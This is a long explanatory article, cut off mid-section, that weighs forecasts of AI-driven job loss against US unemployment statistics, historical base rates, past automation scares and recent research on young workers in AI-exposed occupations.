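# How Likely Is Mass Job Loss from AI? Weighing the Likely Case Against the Extreme One

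## What is being claimed, and how job loss is measured

Technological unemployment is joblessness that arises when machines take over work that people used to do for pay. Artificial intelligence (AI) has revived an old argument about it because current systems can write, calculate and analyse documents, and so could affect office jobs that earlier machines mostly did not. Economists, AI companies and research institutes have published widely differing forecasts of the job losses.

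The best-known high forecast comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. In an interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (28 May 2025), Amodei warned that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs (technology, finance, law, consulting and similar office work) and push unemployment to 10 to 20 percent within one to five years. Near the opposite end, the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank that studies pay and work, considers AI unlikely to threaten American workers' wages and employment directly, and thinks it could raise their living standards if they regain bargaining power.

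Tawil, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, sorts the public debate into three camps. The "alarmed", among them Amodei and the economist Anton Korinek, expect AI to replace a large portion of white-collar labour over roughly a decade. The "patient", such as the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, expect AI to displace some work and assist with other work over several decades or longer. The "excited", such as the investors Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan, expect AI to create more work than it removes. The alarmed and the patient disagree largely about speed. Somebody could believe that AI will eventually do most office work and still expect ordinary unemployment in every year until 2040. Amodei's timeline of one to five years is also much faster than the decade his camp expects.

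So far, US unemployment is far below 10 percent. The latest monthly figures, for November, were published on 4 December in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Situation News Release* (2026). The unemployment rate fell 0.1 percentage points from October to 4.0 percent (Rainey, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, 2026). Labour force participation, the share of adults working or looking for work, slipped to 61.8 percent (Xinhua, *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November*, 2026).

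AI has changed much more than the labour market. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei writes that AI models could hardly produce one sensible line of code four years ago but now write most of the code at the big AI companies, and that gains in finance, law and translation have been similar. But Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* that Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, found no job in the Labor Department's catalogue of occupations for which Claude handles every task.

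### What the unemployment rate counts

The official rate comes from a monthly survey of about 60,000 households. As the technical note to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) for October explains, interviewers' questions place everyone aged 16 or over in one of three groups. People are employed if they did any paid work at all during the survey week, worked in their own business, or were temporarily away from a job. They are unemployed if they had no work, were available for it, and made specific efforts to find it within the past four weeks. (Laid-off workers who expect a recall count as unemployed even if they are not searching.) Everybody else is outside the labour force. Three ratios follow:

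- unemployment rate = unemployed ÷ (employed + unemployed)
- participation rate = (employed + unemployed) ÷ adult population
- employment-population ratio = employed ÷ adult population

The definition of unemployment greatly affects the count. In October the Bureau counted 7.1 million people as unemployed. Another 6.0 million wanted a job but were not counted as unemployed because they had not searched recently or could not start one. The Bureau counted as employed 4.8 million people who were working part time because their hours had been cut or they could not find full-time work.

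Suppose AI eliminated ten million of the jobs that existed in October 2026 and nothing replaced them. What happens to the unemployment rate depends on what those ten million people do next. Starting from the Bureau's October counts, the arithmetic is:

| | October 2026 | All ten million look for work | Half look, half give up | All ten million give up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employed (millions) | 163.6 | 153.6 | 153.6 | 153.6 |
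| Unemployed (millions) | 7.1 | 17.1 | 12.1 | 7.1 |
| Unemployment rate | 4.1% | 10.0% | 7.3% | 4.4% |
| Participation rate | 61.9% | 61.9% | 60.1% | 58.3% |
| Employment-population ratio | 59.3% | 55.7% | 55.7% | 55.7% |

A forecast of 10 percent unemployment would be right if everyone who lost a job kept searching and badly wrong if they all gave up, even though the same number of jobs had gone. Only the employment-population ratio would be the same either way. Giving up is a realistic response. In a 2026 survey of economists, technology workers and professional forecasters, respondents expected lower labor force participation in the fastest AI scenarios (Chivers, 2026, *Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI*).

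A mild version of this split happened recently, when the unemployment rate fell even though a slightly smaller share of adults had work. In November 2025 unemployment was 4.6 percent, as first published in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2025). The Bureau's companion tables on statistical significance (2025) put participation at 62.5 percent and the employment-population ratio at 59.6 percent. A year later unemployment was 0.6 points lower, but participation had fallen by 0.7 points and the employment-population ratio had slipped to 59.3 percent, a figure that Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026) copies from the Bureau's release.

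The Bureau updates its population estimates every January, which makes comparisons across years less reliable. In those 2025 tables, a change in either ratio over longer spans had to be about 0.4 points to count as significant. The fall in participation meets that threshold, but the fall in the employment-population ratio does not. These figures also do not identify AI as the cause, since lower immigration would slow job growth even without AI. Dean Baker, a co-founder of the Center for Economic and Policy Research, told Xinhua that net immigration is near zero, so even 47,000 new jobs a month is enough to hold unemployment steady.

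### Displacement, exposure and wages

Displacement means that a worker loses a job because a machine now does its tasks, whether or not the worker finds another. The unemployment count measures this poorly because it includes many people who weren't displaced and misses some who were. Of October's 7.1 million unemployed, about 3.2 million had lost a job or finished a temporary one. Most of the rest had quit, were returning to the labour force or were entering it for the first time. A displaced bookkeeper who starts a new job before the next survey is never counted as unemployed.

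Displacement also doesn't capture how Amodei and others expect the trouble to begin. In the sequence Axios described, companies first stop opening new positions, then stop refilling the ones people leave, and then replace existing staff. Nobody loses a job during the first two steps. Instead, graduates whom employers would otherwise have hired become new entrants among the unemployed (778,000 in October), take lesser jobs, or stay in education. Half of entry-level office jobs could in principle disappear with very few layoffs.

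Exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up. It is the measure that headlines most often misreport as a forecast, but researchers calculate it by matching tasks to technology, without counting any lost jobs. Liu et al. (2025), in a Brookings paper that covers occupations from 1850 to 2010, had a language model write descriptions of each occupation's tasks, then turned those descriptions and the text of patents into numerical vectors. They classed a task as exposed when its vector was close to those of patents from the same period. This is a sensible way to find where a technology could affect work, but it doesn't show how employers respond.

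Amodei has given a clear example of the difference. At a press event in May 2026, reported in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026), he argued that if AI automates 90 percent of a job, people do the remaining 10 percent, which grows to fill their time while their output rises tenfold. This is a version of the Jevons paradox, named after a nineteenth-century economist who noticed that more efficient steam engines raised total coal use because people found more uses for cheaper power. By this reasoning, an occupation can be 90 percent exposed to AI and lose no jobs, but only if customers want far more of the product. Amodei added that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies, so serious disruption could still come.

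Displacement can also show up as lower wages. If a laid-off paralegal takes a shop job at two thirds of the pay, unemployment and participation do not change, though the worker has lost a third of their pay. According to Rainey, hourly pay rose 3.0 percent in the year to November while inflation was 3.7 percent, so the average hour's pay bought slightly less than a year earlier, even though the unemployment rate fell that month. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a company page with the same title as Amodei's essay, advises governments to watch participation, underemployment, wages and labour's share of national income alongside unemployment, since people may keep their jobs while their pay and security decline.

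### Loss compared with what

"AI will destroy ten million jobs" can describe a gross loss, which counts only the jobs eliminated, or a net loss, which subtracts the jobs created. Employment figures are nearly always net. The drop of 6,000 in US payrolls in November combined losses in leisure and hospitality (31,000), transportation and warehousing (13,000) and government (12,000) with gains in health care (17,000), manufacturing (13,000) and construction (8,000), among other changes. Each industry's figure is also net, since some firms grew while others shrank. AI can create jobs as well as eliminate them, and Rainey credits massive AI investment with helping manufacturing to grow.

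Another comparison, which no statistical office can publish, is between employment with AI and employment in the same years without it. If the economy adds 1.0 million jobs over some period but would have added 1.6 million without AI, then AI has reduced employment by 600,000 even though total employment rose. Conversely, employment totals could fall sharply because a recession destroyed three million jobs for reasons unrelated to AI.

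Economists estimate what employment would have been without AI by comparing workers whose jobs are heavily exposed to it with workers whose jobs are not. McCrory did this and found no relative worsening of unemployment among workers whose tasks people often use Claude to automate. Because the method measures differences between the two groups, it can understate job losses that spread to both. If displaced analysts take less exposed jobs and push other workers out, the gap between the groups narrows even though the harm is no smaller.

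### What "most likely" means

A forecast of unemployment is best thought of as a spread of possible outcomes with a probability on each. Here is a small one, with numbers invented for the purpose:

| Unemployment rate in 2030 | 4% | 5% | 6% | 8% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 40% | 30% | 15% | 10% | 5% |

The mode is the single most probable outcome, 4 percent. The median is the point with half the probability on either side. Outcomes up to 4 percent carry only 40 percent of the probability and outcomes up to 5 percent carry 70, so the median is 5. The mean weights every outcome by its probability:

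0.40 × 4 + 0.30 × 5 + 0.15 × 6 + 0.10 × 8 + 0.05 × 20 = 5.8 percent.

All three are reasonable candidates for a "central case". They differ because the distribution is skewed, with a long tail of bad outcomes. If the worst outcome were 30 percent instead of 20, the mean would rise to 6.3, but the mode and median would not change. A forecaster who reports only the mode therefore tells readers nothing about how bad the tail is.

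Even with these numbers fixed, "most likely" is ambiguous. The most likely single outcome, or mode, is 4 percent unemployment, but unemployment will most likely be above 4 percent, because the other outcomes together have a 60 percent chance. The mode also depends on how the forecaster groups the possibilities. If the forecaster combines 5 and 6 percent as "slightly higher," that group becomes the most likely outcome, at 45 percent. Below, "most likely" means the mode, and it makes sense only alongside the list of outcomes it was chosen from.

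A scenario is a coherent account of one possible future, and it need not come with a probability. Anthropic's recommendations to the US government cover three scenarios, with unemployment at about 5 percent, at 10 percent and at an unprecedented level. The company gives no odds on any of them, so it has not predicted 10 percent unemployment. It has since modelled three levels of disruption to the job market, which Jassem (2026) charted in *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs*. A conditional forecast falls between a scenario and an unconditional forecast. "If AI progress is very fast, participation will fall" is a prediction, but working out the chance that labour force participation will fall also requires an estimate of how likely very fast progress is.

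### Making Amodei's warning checkable

Amodei's May 2025 sentence sounds like a forecast, and parts of it can be made into one. Five choices are most of what this takes, and the same choices work for any claim about AI and jobs.

1. Country. Amodei addressed the US government, so the United States is the natural reading. A worldwide version would be much harder to check, if only because countries measure unemployment differently.
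2. Measure. "Unemployment" should mean the official rate. The choice matters because Amodei also sketched to Axios a future in which "20% of people don't have jobs". Taken literally, that would be a great improvement: with an employment-population ratio of 59.3 percent, about 41 percent of American adults have no job today, most of them retired, studying or otherwise not looking. He presumably meant 20 percent of the labour force.
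3. Threshold. The bottom of the range, 10 percent, is the test. On October's numbers that means about ten million more unemployed people than now, and 20 percent means about 27 million more. Averaging over three months keeps one freak reading from settling the question.
4. Date. One to five years from 28 May 2025 runs from May 2026 to May 2030. The early edge has already gone by, with unemployment between 4.0 and 4.3 percent in every month from March to November 2026. About three and a half years remain.
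5. Cause. A rate of 10 percent brought on by a banking crisis would not vindicate Amodei. The nearest workable test is whether unemployment rises more in occupations that were heavily exposed to AI beforehand.

The full claim, which anyone can check in the summer of 2030, is that *the official US unemployment rate will average at least 10.0 percent over some three consecutive months ending no later than May 2030, and will have risen more in occupations highly exposed to AI in 2025 than in the rest.*

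The other half of the warning, about entry-level jobs, is harder to test. The Bureau's monthly release breaks employment down by industry and unemployment by age, sex, race and education, but it has no category for entry-level office work. Anyone testing the claim would have to define one, perhaps as workers under 27 in a fixed list of occupations, and then decide whether "half" refers to the jobs that existed in 2025 or to those that would have existed in 2030 without AI. Halving entry-level office jobs also wouldn't necessarily raise unemployment to the 10 to 20 percent Amodei warned of. For those losses alone to bring it to 10 percent, there would have to be about twenty million such jobs to begin with, one for every eight employed Americans, and none of the ten million people who lost them could find other work. For unemployment to reach 20 percent, entry-level office jobs would have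 to make up a third of all employment, so the top of Amodei's range would require job losses well beyond junior office staff.

The forecast is also hard to test because it uses the word "could". Axios presented 20 percent unemployment as one very possible scenario in Amodei's mind, and no outcome can contradict a claim that something is possible. If he meant a 25 percent chance, he thought ordinary unemployment in 2030 was three times as likely. Stating a probability would help, but a single outcome still can't refute a probability strictly between zero and one. It can count for or against a forecaster who has made many such predictions.

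The cause of any change in employment will also remain partly uncertain, because nobody will observe a 2030 without AI. Warnings can affect the outcome too. Amodei writes in the June essay that he speaks up to give policymakers and companies the best chance to adapt. If they adapt and unemployment stays low, the outcome will look the same as if there had never been a danger.

His later statements are mostly harder to test. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (reviewed in Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*), he warned of a lasting underclass of people who are unemployed *or* on very low wages, which an unemployment figure alone can't confirm or rule out. In June, after his more hopeful remarks in May, he wrote of a "decent possibility" of "significant enduring job loss", with no figure and no date. That month Anthropic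 similarly wrote in *A policy framework for AI’s impact on work* (2026) that some displacement may be an intrinsic consequence of the technology, "though we cannot say how much". This may well be a more honest statement of what anyone knows, but it can't be proved wrong.

A forecast's deadline can also move when the forecast is repeated. On 25 November 2026, Puri (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years*, still reported Amodei's warning with a five-year horizon. Five years from the original interview is May 2030, but five years from that article is November 2031. The period has to be counted from the day the forecaster first made the claim, because otherwise each repetition postpones the deadline.

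McCrory's prediction, from July 2026, is easier to check: "I don’t expect unemployment to be noticeably higher a year from now", or at least not because of AI. The unemployment rate in the summer of 2027 can be compared with the 4.2 percent recorded in June 2026, though someone will first have to decide how large a rise counts as noticeable. The prediction is compatible with Amodei's forecast because its one-year period ends almost three years before his five-year period does. Lichtenberg presented it as a rebuttal of Amodei's warning, which it is only as a description of 2026.

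## Starting from the historical record

US unemployment has occasionally reached 10 percent for reasons unrelated to AI. The frequency of those episodes is the base rate for Amodei's warning. A sensible forecaster starts from that rate and adjusts it up or down as evidence about AI comes in.

### How often unemployment reaches 10 percent

The official monthly U.S. unemployment series starts in 1948, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Where can I find the unemployment rate for previous years*. The Rhode Island Department of Labor and Training's *United States Labor Force Statistics* (2026), which reproduces the Bureau's figures from 1978 onwards, lists 15 months at 10.0 percent or higher: September 1982 to June 1983, October 2009, and April to July 2020. Before 1978, the highest monthly rate was 9.0 percent, in May 1975. Unemployment was therefore in double digits in 15 of the 946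 months with figures through November 2026 (October 2025 has none), or 1.6 percent.

Most forecasts ask something different, namely whether the rate will get there at any point over several years. For that, the number of episodes matters more than the number of months. Three episodes in 78.9 years is about one every 26 years. If they arrive at random and at a steady rate, the chance of at least one in a five-year span is

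1 − e^(−5 × 3 ÷ 78.9) = 17 percent,

or about one in six. Anyone who distrusts the formula can count instead. The series contains 888 different runs of 60 consecutive months, and 192 of them (22 percent) include a month at 10 percent. With only three episodes to go on, the gap between 17 and 22 isn't worth arguing over.

Treating each month as an independent draw overstates the five-year figure because bad months come in clusters. Sixty such draws at 1.6 percent each would give a 62 percent chance of at least one bad month, about three times too high.

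Small changes in the wording of the question move the answer a long way:

| Question about the US unemployment rate | Record since 1948 | Base rate |
|---|---|---|
| Is it 10.0% or more in a given month? | 15 of 946 months | 1.6% |
| Does it touch 10.0% in any month of a five-year span? | 3 episodes | 17% |
| Does it average 10.0% over three months, within five years? | 2 episodes | 12% |
| Does it average 10.0% over a calendar year? | Never (highest: 9.7%, 1982) | No cases |
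| Does it reach 15% in any month? | Never (highest: 14.8%, April 2020) | No cases |

October 2009 accounts for the entire drop from 17 to 12 percent. Unemployment was 10.0 percent that month, up from 9.8 in September, and fell to 9.9 in November. The unrounded October figure was 9.98, so one of the three episodes counts only because of rounding. The checkable version of Amodei's claim requires a three-month average and has about three and a half years left to run. Its probability based on the historical record is roughly 8 percent, before adding the condition that unemployment must rise more in occupations exposed to AI.

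We learn almost nothing about AI from a forecast that unemployment has a 20 percent chance of reaching 10 percent within five years, because the record of the past eight decades would suggest the same chance without considering AI.

Unemployment can rise quickly from a low rate like today's. It was 4.4 percent in May 2007, 29 months before it reached 10, and 3.5 percent in February 2020, two months before it reached 14.8. The share of months with unemployment above 10 percent also depends on when the series starts. By the usual estimates, unemployment was above 10 percent in every year from 1931 to 1940, so in a series that began in 1930, more than one month in ten would be above that level. Whether to include the Depression depends on whether one expects the institutions that now cushion slumps, such as deposit insurance and unemployment benefits, to keep working in the future being forecast.

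Automation caused none of the three episodes of 10 percent unemployment since 1948. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, caused the first by raising interest rates to stop inflation. A financial crisis caused the second, and a pandemic caused the third. The one-in-six figure is therefore the base rate for 10 percent unemployment from any cause.

### What became of earlier forecasts

John Maynard Keynes popularised the term "technological unemployment" in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930). He called the problem "only a temporary phase of maladjustment", so it is unfair to cite him as an early alarmist, as people sometimes do. He expected living standards in the leading countries to be four to eight times higher within a century, and US output per person has risen roughly sixfold. His forecast for leisure was much less accurate. He imagined that a fifteen-hour week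 might be enough to share out the remaining work, but the average American private-sector job still takes about 34 hours a week. The unemployment of his own time came from a collapse in spending. The US rate fell from 14.6 percent in 1940 to 1.2 percent in 1944, although employers had not given up their machines.

The next big scare followed a recession. In February 1961, with unemployment on its way to 7.1 percent, *TIME* ran an article called "The Automation Jobless", which Timothy Taylor quotes in Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2014). Many of its claims resemble those made today, including that the new industries employ few people and that automation has begun to eliminate office jobs too.

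Three years later the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964), whose members included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal, sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum about "cybernation", its word for computers joined to self-regulating machines. The committee argued that cybernation would yield almost unlimited output with less and less human labour, and it had respectable evidence. Output per hour had grown by more than 3.5 percent a year from 1961 to 1963, well above its historical average. Unemployment had stayed at or above 5.5 percent so far that decade. The committee estimated that over eight million people wanted work, twice the official count, which left out the many who had stopped looking. It attributed only about 200,000 of the 4.3 million jobs created between 1957 and 1962 to private industry's own efforts. It expected no significant job creation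 in the private sector in the coming years if cybernation spread through the service industries, as many authorities predicted.

The annual unemployment rate fell from 5.2 percent in 1964 to 3.8 percent in 1966 and 3.5 percent in 1969, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor Force Statistics from the Current Population Survey* (2024). Private employers added more than nine million jobs over those five years.

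In his *Letter to the President of the Senate and to the Speaker* (1964), Johnson had already asked Congress for a commission on automation two weeks before the committee wrote to him. The report by the National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress, *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), nevertheless amounts to a reply to the committee. It starts from the identity that unemployment falls only when output grows faster than output per hour and the labour force combined, after allowing for any fall in hours worked. Between 1953 and 1960 the labour force was growing faster than before, but output growth had slowed from 5.2 to 2.4 percent a year. By the commission's arithmetic, another 0.4 points of growth a year would have kept unemployment from rising. The commission wrote that "technology eliminates jobs, not work" and blamed the rise in unemployment on weak demand.

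The commission was right about its own decade, the period to which Congress had limited it. Unemployment fell with help from a tax cut in 1964 and then heavy government spending on the war in Vietnam, both of which the commission's chairman mentions. The episode is therefore evidence that an economy can absorb rapid automation when policymakers keep demand growing, but weaker evidence that it will do so without their help.

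*The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013) estimated that about 47 percent of US jobs were at risk from computerisation, the most quoted number in the literature. At a workshop, machine-learning researchers read the task descriptions of 70 occupations and marked each occupation as fully automatable or not. An algorithm then learned how those marks related to nine job traits, such as manual dexterity, originality and persuasion, and used the traits to score 702 occupations between 0 and 1. The 47 percent is the share of American workers in occupations that scored 0.7 or more, which the paper counted as high risk.

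This figure measures exposure. Osborne and Frey (2018), in *Automation and the future of work*, later protested that it "wasn't even a prediction" and didn't show how fast automation would happen. They point out that the same exercise in 1900 would probably have produced a similar figure, since over 40 percent of the workforce was then in agriculture and less than 2 percent is now. That estimate would have been correct, but nobody could have used it to predict unemployment in 1905.

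Still, readers had some reason to take the 47 percent as a forecast. The Oxford Martin School's *Robot-proof* (2019), from Frey and Osborne's own institute, calls it "a startling prediction". Seven years after the paper was published, Frey told the New Statesman that it was "the most methodologically solid prediction out there". Coelli and Borland point out in *Behind the headline number* (2019) that the 2017 version of the paper said computers were likely to replace the high-scoring occupations "relatively soon".

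The 2013 estimate was wrong if read as a forecast of mass job loss. In the ten years from September 2013, the number of employed Americans rose by about 17 million and unemployment fell from 7.2 to 3.7 percent. Coelli and Borland set a fairer test by asking whether the scores helped to explain which occupations grew or shrank between 2013 and 2018. Once they had allowed for how routine each job was, which economists already measured, the scores added nothing, though five years is short for an estimate with a horizon of ten or twenty. They also objected that the workshop had labelled accountants automatable even though accounting requires interpretation, which was then widely thought beyond AI. That objection is weaker now that AI can do some interpretation. Other researchers reworked the method with data on individual workers and got estimates of 9 and 14 percent of jobs at high risk, but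 their only evidence on what machines could do was the same 70 hand-made labels.

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists because software would read scans better than they could within five years, or perhaps ten. In 2025 American hospitals offered a record number of radiology training places. Hinton has since said that he spoke too broadly and was wrong about the timing but not the direction. Software now reads many scans, but reading scans is only one part of a radiologist's job, and hospitals have wanted more scans.

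Forecasts of which kinds of work would decline have done much better. In 1960 the economist Herbert Simon predicted, without giving a date, that computers would take over routine, rule-based jobs, and those jobs did shrink in the decades after 1980. The forecasts that went wrong mostly added a date or a national total to a reasonable guess about the direction.

Earlier warnings also tended to appear when jobs were scarce. Keynes wrote at the start of the Depression, and the 1964 committee wrote after years of slack. Frey and Osborne cited poor labour markets as one reason the debate had revived. At such times, people can easily blame machines for job losses caused by weak spending. Amodei spoke in May 2025, when unemployment was 4.3 percent, so this particular mistake can't explain his warning.

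Sceptics can be wrong too. Frey and Osborne cite a 2004 book in which the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane thought a left turn across oncoming traffic too complicated to program. Google announced its self-driving cars six years later. Lists of failed forecasts, including this one, are also a biased sample, because people remember the alarming ones.

### Harm that the unemployment rate missed

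The reassuring version of this history concentrates on the number of jobs. Wages in early industrial Britain look worse. Frey and Osborne summarise four sets of estimates, which disagree badly:

| Researchers | Finding on British workers |
|---|---|
| Clark | Real wages rose faster than output per person, 1760–1860 |
| Lindert and Williamson | Real wages nearly doubled, 1820–1850 |
| Feinstein | Living standards rose by less than 15 percent, 1770–1870 |
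| Allen | Real wages stagnated from 1800 to 1850 while output per worker grew |

On Allen's figures, a worker who was twenty in 1800 would have been seventy before pay began to keep up with productivity. On Clark's figures, unskilled workers gained more from the Industrial Revolution than any other group. The researchers agree that average living standards eventually improved a lot, but differ on whether the people who lived through the change saw much of that improvement. Skilled artisans had the most to lose, because the early factories replaced their skills with simpler tasks that untrained workers could do. Between 1811 and 1816 some of them, the Luddites, smashed machines, and the government sent 12,000 men against them.

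Job losses can also be concentrated in one place and persist there. American coal mining lost 46 percent of its jobs in the seven years to 1954, and the chairman of the National Commission called Appalachia "evidence of our failure to cope" with such closures.

The closest modern parallel is the surge in Chinese imports to the United States, which levelled off around 2010. The economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson followed the districts whose factories faced the most competition from those imports. In 2019, employment and incomes there were still lower than they would have been without the surge. Few people had moved away, and new employers had not made up for the lost jobs. Yet national unemployment that September was 3.5 percent, a fifty-year low.

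Trade differs from automation, and office workers are usually better educated than factory workers and can often do the same work in another industry. But the case shows that a shock can badly damage local economies for a decade without appearing in the headline unemployment rate.

### "It has never happened before"

Many people doubt the warnings because technology has never caused lasting mass unemployment. This describes the past well. US unemployment averaged 3.8 percent in 1948 and was 4 percent in November 2026, according to the Associated Press' *November jobs report* (2026). The computer, the industrial robot and the internet all arrived in between. If machines steadily pushed people out of work, the rate should have risen, but it is about the same.

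The historical record gives only limited evidence about the future. The years since 1948 contain fifteen complete five-year spans, and automation did not push unemployment to 10 percent in any of them. But if the chance of that happening were 10 percent in every span, there would still be about a one in five chance of seeing no cases in all fifteen (0.9 to the power of 15 is 0.21). If the chance were 18 percent per span, the probability of seeing none would be about one in twenty, and at 40 percent it would be about one in two thousand. The record is therefore strong evidence against a large, constant risk, but it is easily compatible with a modest one.

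An old rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace turns a clean record into a number by adding one imaginary hit and one imaginary miss:

(0 + 1) ÷ (15 + 2) = 6 percent per five-year span.

The rule treats every probability from 0 to 100 percent as equally plausible beforehand, which pushes the estimate up. Including the nineteenth century's periods without mass job loss would lower it. About 6 percent or less is a reasonable starting estimate for anyone who sees AI as one more technology in the line from the steam engine to the internet.

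Whether AI belongs in that line is the hard part, and counting can't settle it.

### Which past to compare AI with

Any event can be grouped with different sets of past events, and the estimated chance of an outcome depends on the set chosen. Statisticians call this the reference-class problem. AI can reasonably be compared with steam, electricity and computers, or with sudden collapses of a region's main industry. None of the cases in the first group ended in permanent mass unemployment, though one may have included fifty years of flat wages. In the second group, lasting local damage looks normal.

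A third, much more frightening comparison comes from the economist Wassily Leontief, who likened workers to horses. America's horse population grew throughout the nineteenth century even as railways spread, because goods still had to get to and from the stations. Then engines became able to do nearly everything a horse did, and the number of horses and mules fell from about 26 million in the 1910s to about 3 million in 1960. In 1900, the historical record would have given little reason to expect this decline, since no invention had yet reduced the demand for horses.

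When machines took over weaving and farm work, people moved into tasks that machines could not yet do, many of which had not existed before. Horses had no other work to move into. The commission's distinction between jobs and work depends on people having new tasks to do. The argument for treating AI as different is that it may also do those new tasks, almost as soon as anyone thinks of them. If so, the commission's remedy would work less well, since extra spending would raise output without raising employment much. Axios' *Expert doubles down* reports that Frey also rejects the view that upheaval always brings enough new work.

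One reply is that people have said all this before. The 1964 committee also thought its revolution was unlike earlier ones, because it was so fast and because machines were acquiring, in the Labor Secretary's phrase, skills equivalent to a high school diploma. Taylor, on the Conversable Economist blog, is wary of such claims because they sound plausible at the time and less so a decade later. That is a good reason to distrust anyone's feeling that the present is unique, but it is weaker evidence about the machines themselves. The committee was wrong about what computers could do in 1964, when none could hold a conversation or pass a school examination. Today's systems write most of the code at the companies that build them, so the premise that was false in 1964 is now at least partly true.

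A better reply is that technology reaches workplaces slowly, and people can use the delay to change jobs. One study for the commission found that an innovation took 37 years to get from basic discovery to commercial product early in the twentieth century, and 14 years after 1945. Another found that it then took one to 15 years for half the firms in an industry to adopt it. Replacing horses took about half a century. AI is mostly software, so it may well spread faster than diesel locomotives did. Even so, a technology that will eventually do every task might take thirty years to displace most workers, and many of them would retire in that time.

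People also differ from horses in that they own things and vote, and some customers will pay extra for a human nurse or teacher. These differences affect how well people would live more than whether employers would need them.

The disagreement is about who will do the new work, which can be observed. If firms that adopt AI hire people for tasks that did not exist five years earlier, the comparison with electricity and computers holds, and 6 percent is a reasonable place to start. If output grows in those firms but AI systems do the new tasks too, the forecaster should give more weight to the comparison with horses, which were displaced after 1900 even though earlier technology had not displaced them.

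## Weighing what the labour-market data show so far

AI has had no clear effect on the US unemployment rate in the four years since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. But researchers have found a weaker job market for workers in their early twenties in the occupations AI could affect most, and they disagree about whether AI caused it. The cause matters for Amodei's forecast because he expected companies to stop hiring junior workers before they laid anyone off.

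### The gap among young workers

The evidence that started this argument comes from the payroll company ADP. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, followed a fixed set of firms, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees between them, from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by exposure, using a language model's ratings of each occupation's tasks, and divided them into fifths. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the two most exposed fifths fell about 11 percent between November 2022 and June 2026. In the other three it grew about 10 percent. Had the exposed occupations kept pace, they would now have 110 young workers for every 100 they had at the start. They have 89, so the shortfall is

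1 − 89 ÷ 110 = 19 percent.

The better-known figure of 13 percent comes from the paper's first version in August 2025. The three economists estimated it using a regression that controls for changes affecting each firm as a whole, and the same method gave 16 percent with data two months newer. They now lead with the simple calculation above, which gives 15 percent for July 2025. By this calculation, the gap widened by four points in eleven months.

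Older workers show no comparable gap. Employment of 35- to 49-year-olds in the two most exposed fifths of occupations rose by about 10 percent. The gap among young workers comes from firms hiring fewer of them, not from faster job losses. Separations, meaning workers leaving a firm for any reason, have fallen since 2022 in both exposed and less exposed occupations.

Some details point towards AI. Anthropic publishes data on what people ask Claude to do, and separates requests that hand over a task from those in which the user works alongside the system. Young people's employment fell most in occupations where users mainly hand over tasks, by about 10 points for each standard deviation on that scale, but had no significant link with working alongside the system. A general hiring slowdown would also hurt young people most, because they are looking for first jobs, and exposed occupations recruit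 more people straight from university. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that they see a similar divergence in jobs that don't need a degree.

Education is still the biggest difficulty in their own data. They find that young people's employment fell 18 points further in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth, but the gap halves to 9 points once they allow for the share of graduates in each occupation. In a larger set of firms, the same adjustment reduces the gap from 19 points to 6, which is not statistically significant. Nobody can fully separate the effects of education and AI exposure, because no occupation in the least exposed fifth has a workforce with more than 35 percent graduates. Allowing for education is right if the pandemic damaged recent graduates' schooling, but it removes part of the effect the researchers want to measure if AI mainly replaces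 what people learn at university.

A comparison with official statistics is more worrying. Between 2022 and 2024 the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was about 13 points in the ADP sample but only 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey whose margin of error for that figure includes zero. ADP's clients in the sample are bigger than the average firm and employ more people in exposed occupations. In their summary *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (12 August 2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues trace the discrepancy mainly to education, health care and public administration, and partly to revised population weights. The survey comparison stops in 2024, so it can't confirm or refute the widening since then.

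Other datasets suggest that the gap is real but perhaps smaller. According to SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, researchers have found similar falls in the hiring of young AI-exposed workers in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. That starting date makes it harder to attribute the falls to AI.

### Did it start too early?

*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) uses state unemployment insurance records from January 2015 to October 2025 to estimate the chance that a worker in each of 22 broad occupation groups was claiming benefits in a given month. People in occupations exposed to AI, such as programmers and office staff, normally claim much less often than builders. The gap began to shrink in early 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, and claims in the most exposed occupations levelled off after the launch instead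 of climbing faster.

Several other things happened in 2022. In March the Federal Reserve began its steepest run of interest-rate rises in four decades. Technology firms were reversing a pandemic hiring spree. A change in tax law also made developers more expensive to employ, because companies had to spread the deduction for their salaries over five years. Frank and colleagues don't choose between these causes, but their results depend heavily on the method. In their regressions, the position of exposed occupations tracks the Federal Reserve's interest rate, and once they allow for this, the period after ChatGPT's release explains almost nothing more. If they leave interest rates out, they find a large and highly significant "ChatGPT effect" in the same records.

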